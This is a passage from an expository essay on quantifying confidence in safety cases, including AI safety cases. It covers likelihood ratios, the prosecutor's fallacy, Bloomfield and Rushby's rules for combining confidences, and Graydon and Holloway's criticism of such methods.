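One of their invented examples shows why both checks are useful. A correct system passes its tests with probability 98.53% and an incorrect one with probability 33.07%. After a pass, the system is correct with probability 99.49%, but most of that confidence comes from a prior of about 98.5%. The likelihood ratio is only about 3, or 4.7 decibans, so the evidence would fail a threshold of 10 decibans. An owner who could tolerate 1% doubt was almost confident enough before the tests began.

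Even if the tests fail, the system still has a 59% probability of being correct, although a failure provides more than 16 decibans of evidence against it. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the weak evidence to a poor test oracle. In their model, requiring a specification that is easy to test raises the likelihood ratio to about 7.5 and the posterior after a pass to 99.85%. They stress that the input figures are not realistic. The example is useful because it shows which part of the testing to improve, which a reader could not tell from the original posterior of 99.49%.

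### Leaving the prior to the decision-maker

The best defence of reporting only the weight of evidence is that the assessor and the decision-maker have different jobs. The assessor reports the likelihood ratio, and the decision-maker combines it with a prior and weighs the consequences of each option.

Forensic science offers a precedent. Under the 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), forensic scientists report how probable their findings are under each of two competing accounts, usually the prosecution's and the defence's. They do not report how probable either account is. A glass expert knows how often fragments match by chance, but the court also hears other evidence, such as motives, alibis and witness testimony.

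This division of labour also helps to prevent the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. Suppose one of a city's million people committed a crime and left a trace that is certain to match them and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any innocent person. A match has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, or 40 decibans. But about 100 innocent people in the city would also match, so without other evidence a matching suspect has only about a 1% chance of being guilty. A prosecutor who committed the fallacy would claim that the suspect had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent, when the chance is about 99%.

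A safety engineer would make the same mistake by arguing that only 20% of defective monitors pass, so a monitor that passed has a 20% chance of being defective. That chance is 65% for the sceptic and 2% for the optimist.

The statisticians Steven Lund and Hari Iyer objected in 2017 that the likelihood ratio is itself a personal judgement. They argued that Bayesian decision theory applies to people's use of their own likelihood ratios and does not justify a court in adopting an expert's. They wanted experts to show how much the ratio changes under different reasonable assumptions. Gittelson and colleagues replied in 2018 that nobody expects a court to accept an expert's ratio without question. Courts already examine the basis for such figures, and Gittelson and colleagues still considered the ratio the most informative summary of the evidence, provided the expert explains how they arrived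 at it.

Both sides therefore want the expert to disclose the assumptions, and the objection is particularly strong for safety claims. The optimist's remaining doubt after a pass is 0.022 if hidden faults make up 16% of the possible defects, but 0.055 if they make up half. An owner who accepts a doubt of up to 0.04 would install the monitor in the first case but not in the second. This owner needs the two likelihoods and the reasons for them as well as the deciban figure.

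The separation of roles is also less clear in safety than in court. A court hears from both sides, but a regulator may get most of its information about a new system from the developer, including the basis for its prior. Sometimes the developer also makes the decision. Barrett and colleagues expect executives to decide whether to deploy an AI system, and some of them may have little technical background, so their priors may be worse than the assessor's.

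The decision-maker doesn't need an exact prior, though. Two independent passes have a combined likelihood ratio of about 24, so an owner who can accept a doubt of 0.001 needs a prior of at least 0.977. For an owner who can accept a doubt of 0.1, one pass is enough if the prior is at least 0.65. The owner only has to judge whether the prior is above or below this break-even value, and the methods for bounding a prior may be enough to settle that. If the assessor reports the break-even prior alongside the weight, the owner can see what they still have to judge.

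### Carrying probabilities up a whole argument

The decision usually concerns the top claim of a safety case, while the evidence bears on claims much lower down. In the cyberattack fragment that Barrett and colleagues studied, for example, the main claim is that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This requires the developer to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five days and shut the system down within one more day.

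Each of these three steps needs evidence and a supporting condition, such as the emergency test being realistic. A seventh component is the condition of no delays between the steps. In Barrett and colleagues' illustrative figures, confidence in the three steps is 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying these gives about 22% confidence in the whole fragment, while adding up the doubts gives a lower bound of zero.

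An assessor who started at even odds would need a likelihood ratio of about 140, or 21 decibans, to reach the 99.3% that each component needs for 95% overall. If the owner wanted a doubt of 0.001 about the whole fragment, the doubts about the components would have to average about 0.00014, which takes a ratio of about 7,000 for each. A single threshold for all evidence does not account for how many claims the argument depends on.

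Barrett and colleagues also used language models to try out their procedure for producing probabilities. They gave 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the roles of different experts and asked how likely each of eight defeaters in a cyber safety case was to hold up. For seven of the eight, the answers were between 62% and 73%. Barrett and colleagues expected further work to remove or reduce most of these defeaters.

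They had first tested the procedure on 100 forecasting questions with known answers. Its probabilities were better calibrated than the forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, but less extreme. A procedure that tends to avoid extreme probabilities may be poorly suited to distinguishing a probability of 98% from one of 99.3%.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 method

In the earlier version of Assurance 2.0, assessors multiplied confidences or added up doubts at every step. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this for general use, because the resulting confidence in the top claim is always very low and hardly depends on the content of the argument. In their 2025 method, assessors start with the posterior for each claim at the end of a branch, then choose the calculation for each step based on how the narrower claims support the broader one.

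If two lines of argument address the same concerns in different ways, the assessor multiplies the doubts. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. The combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005, which leaves 99.5% confidence. The assessor then multiplies this by the confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone.

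If the narrower claims cover separate situations, the assessor takes an average weighted by how much of the risk each situation carries. If each claim builds on the one before, the assessor multiplies conditional probabilities. The claims in Barrett and colleagues' example build on one another, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that 22% was the correct result.

Their comparison applies the rules to three claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. When the claims are taken in sequence, the second has a probability of 0.89 given the first, and the third has a probability of 0.95 given the first two.

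| Relation between the three claims | Calculation | Confidence in the broader claim |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | One minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All necessary and independent | Product of the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the previous ones | Product of the conditional probabilities | 0.761 |
| Each covers an equal, separate part | Average | 0.85 |
| All address the same concerns, with complete overlap | Highest confidence | 0.90 |
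| All address the same concerns independently | One minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

Depending on the rule, the doubt about the broader claim ranges from 0.3% to 45%, so the choice of rule can matter far more than small errors in the confidences. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying more than one rule when the assessor does not know how the claims depend on each other. For two claims at 49% confidence each, multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence that at least one is true, but the correct figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

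Multiplying doubts can also count the prior twice. Suppose the optimist calculates a posterior from each of two independent passes alone and treats the two results as separate lines of argument. Each leaves a doubt of 0.022, and their product is about 0.0005, which would satisfy the owner who needs 0.001. Applying Bayes' rule to both passes together gives a doubt of 0.0046, about nine times as much, because it counts the optimist's initial doubt of 0.1 only once.

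Bloomfield and Rushby's diagrams suggest a way to avoid this by showing how much of the concern about a claim each argument removes. A pass leaves about 22% of the optimist's initial doubt of 0.1. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.22 twice gives about 0.005, close to the correct answer. The assessor therefore has to keep the prior separate from what each test adds, as the likelihood ratio does.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider two hazards that carry 60% and 30% of the risk, with the remaining 10% in other cases. Confidence in the three corresponding claims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the average weighted by risk is 90.5%. This is better understood as the chance that the system handles whichever situation arises than as the posterior probability that it handles all three. It may be the right figure for estimating losses, but a claim about all three situations can't be more probable than the least probable of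 the three claims, which is 80%.

### Graydon and Holloway's criticism

The strongest criticism of such calculations came from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), who reviewed 12 methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five methods used Bayesian belief networks, one used weighted averages, and six used Dempster-Shafer theory (which separates disbelief from uncertainty) or related approaches. Most of the inventors had supported their method with a single example that gave a plausible answer, and only two methods came with any empirical assessment.

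Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the 12 methods, so Bloomfield and Rushby slightly overstate this when they write that all the methods failed. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system should enter service.

In one kind of counterexample, a broad claim depends on 20 narrower ones, and confidence is high in 19 of them but very low in the last. Many methods still give high confidence in the broad claim. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their calculations would too, but reply that assessors should already have rejected the argument, since nobody would judge the weak claim true. This reply is convincing if confidence in the weak claim is 5%, but less so if it is 85%, because assessors might well accept that claim as true. If confidence in each of the other 19 were 99%, the average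 would be 98.3%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assessors should notice such a claim by checking the confidence figures throughout the argument, not only the one at the top.

Another counterexample starts with two claims at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If someone divides the first into ten smaller claims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived and argue that a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. Their own weighted formula provides a better answer, because the result stays at 72.5% if the ten smaller claims together keep the original weight of one half.

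Bloomfield and Rushby's method has a clearer advantage in a third example, where a system's safety depends on its hazard list being complete. In one older method, cutting confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in the list, so their figure drops from 89.9% to 0.009%.

However, handling these counterexamples does not show that the new method gives accurate posteriors. Bloomfield and Rushby tested it on constructed examples, whereas Graydon and Holloway had asked for controlled experiments or historical studies. Practitioners are doubtful too. In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 people who work on assurance cases had a negative view of quantitative methods, and one had a positive view.

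Avoiding numbers has its own risks. Bloomfield and Rushby note that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted the words "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They also give an example of the risk in using numbers. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about the rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

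Bloomfield and Rushby mainly want to use the calculations for comparisons, such as deciding which part of a safety case needs more work or how much assurance effort can be left out for a lower-risk system. These uses need less accuracy than a decision to deploy. An assessor whose figures are all somewhat too high may still find the weakest branch of a case, but the same figures could lead the plant's owner to choose the wrong monitor.
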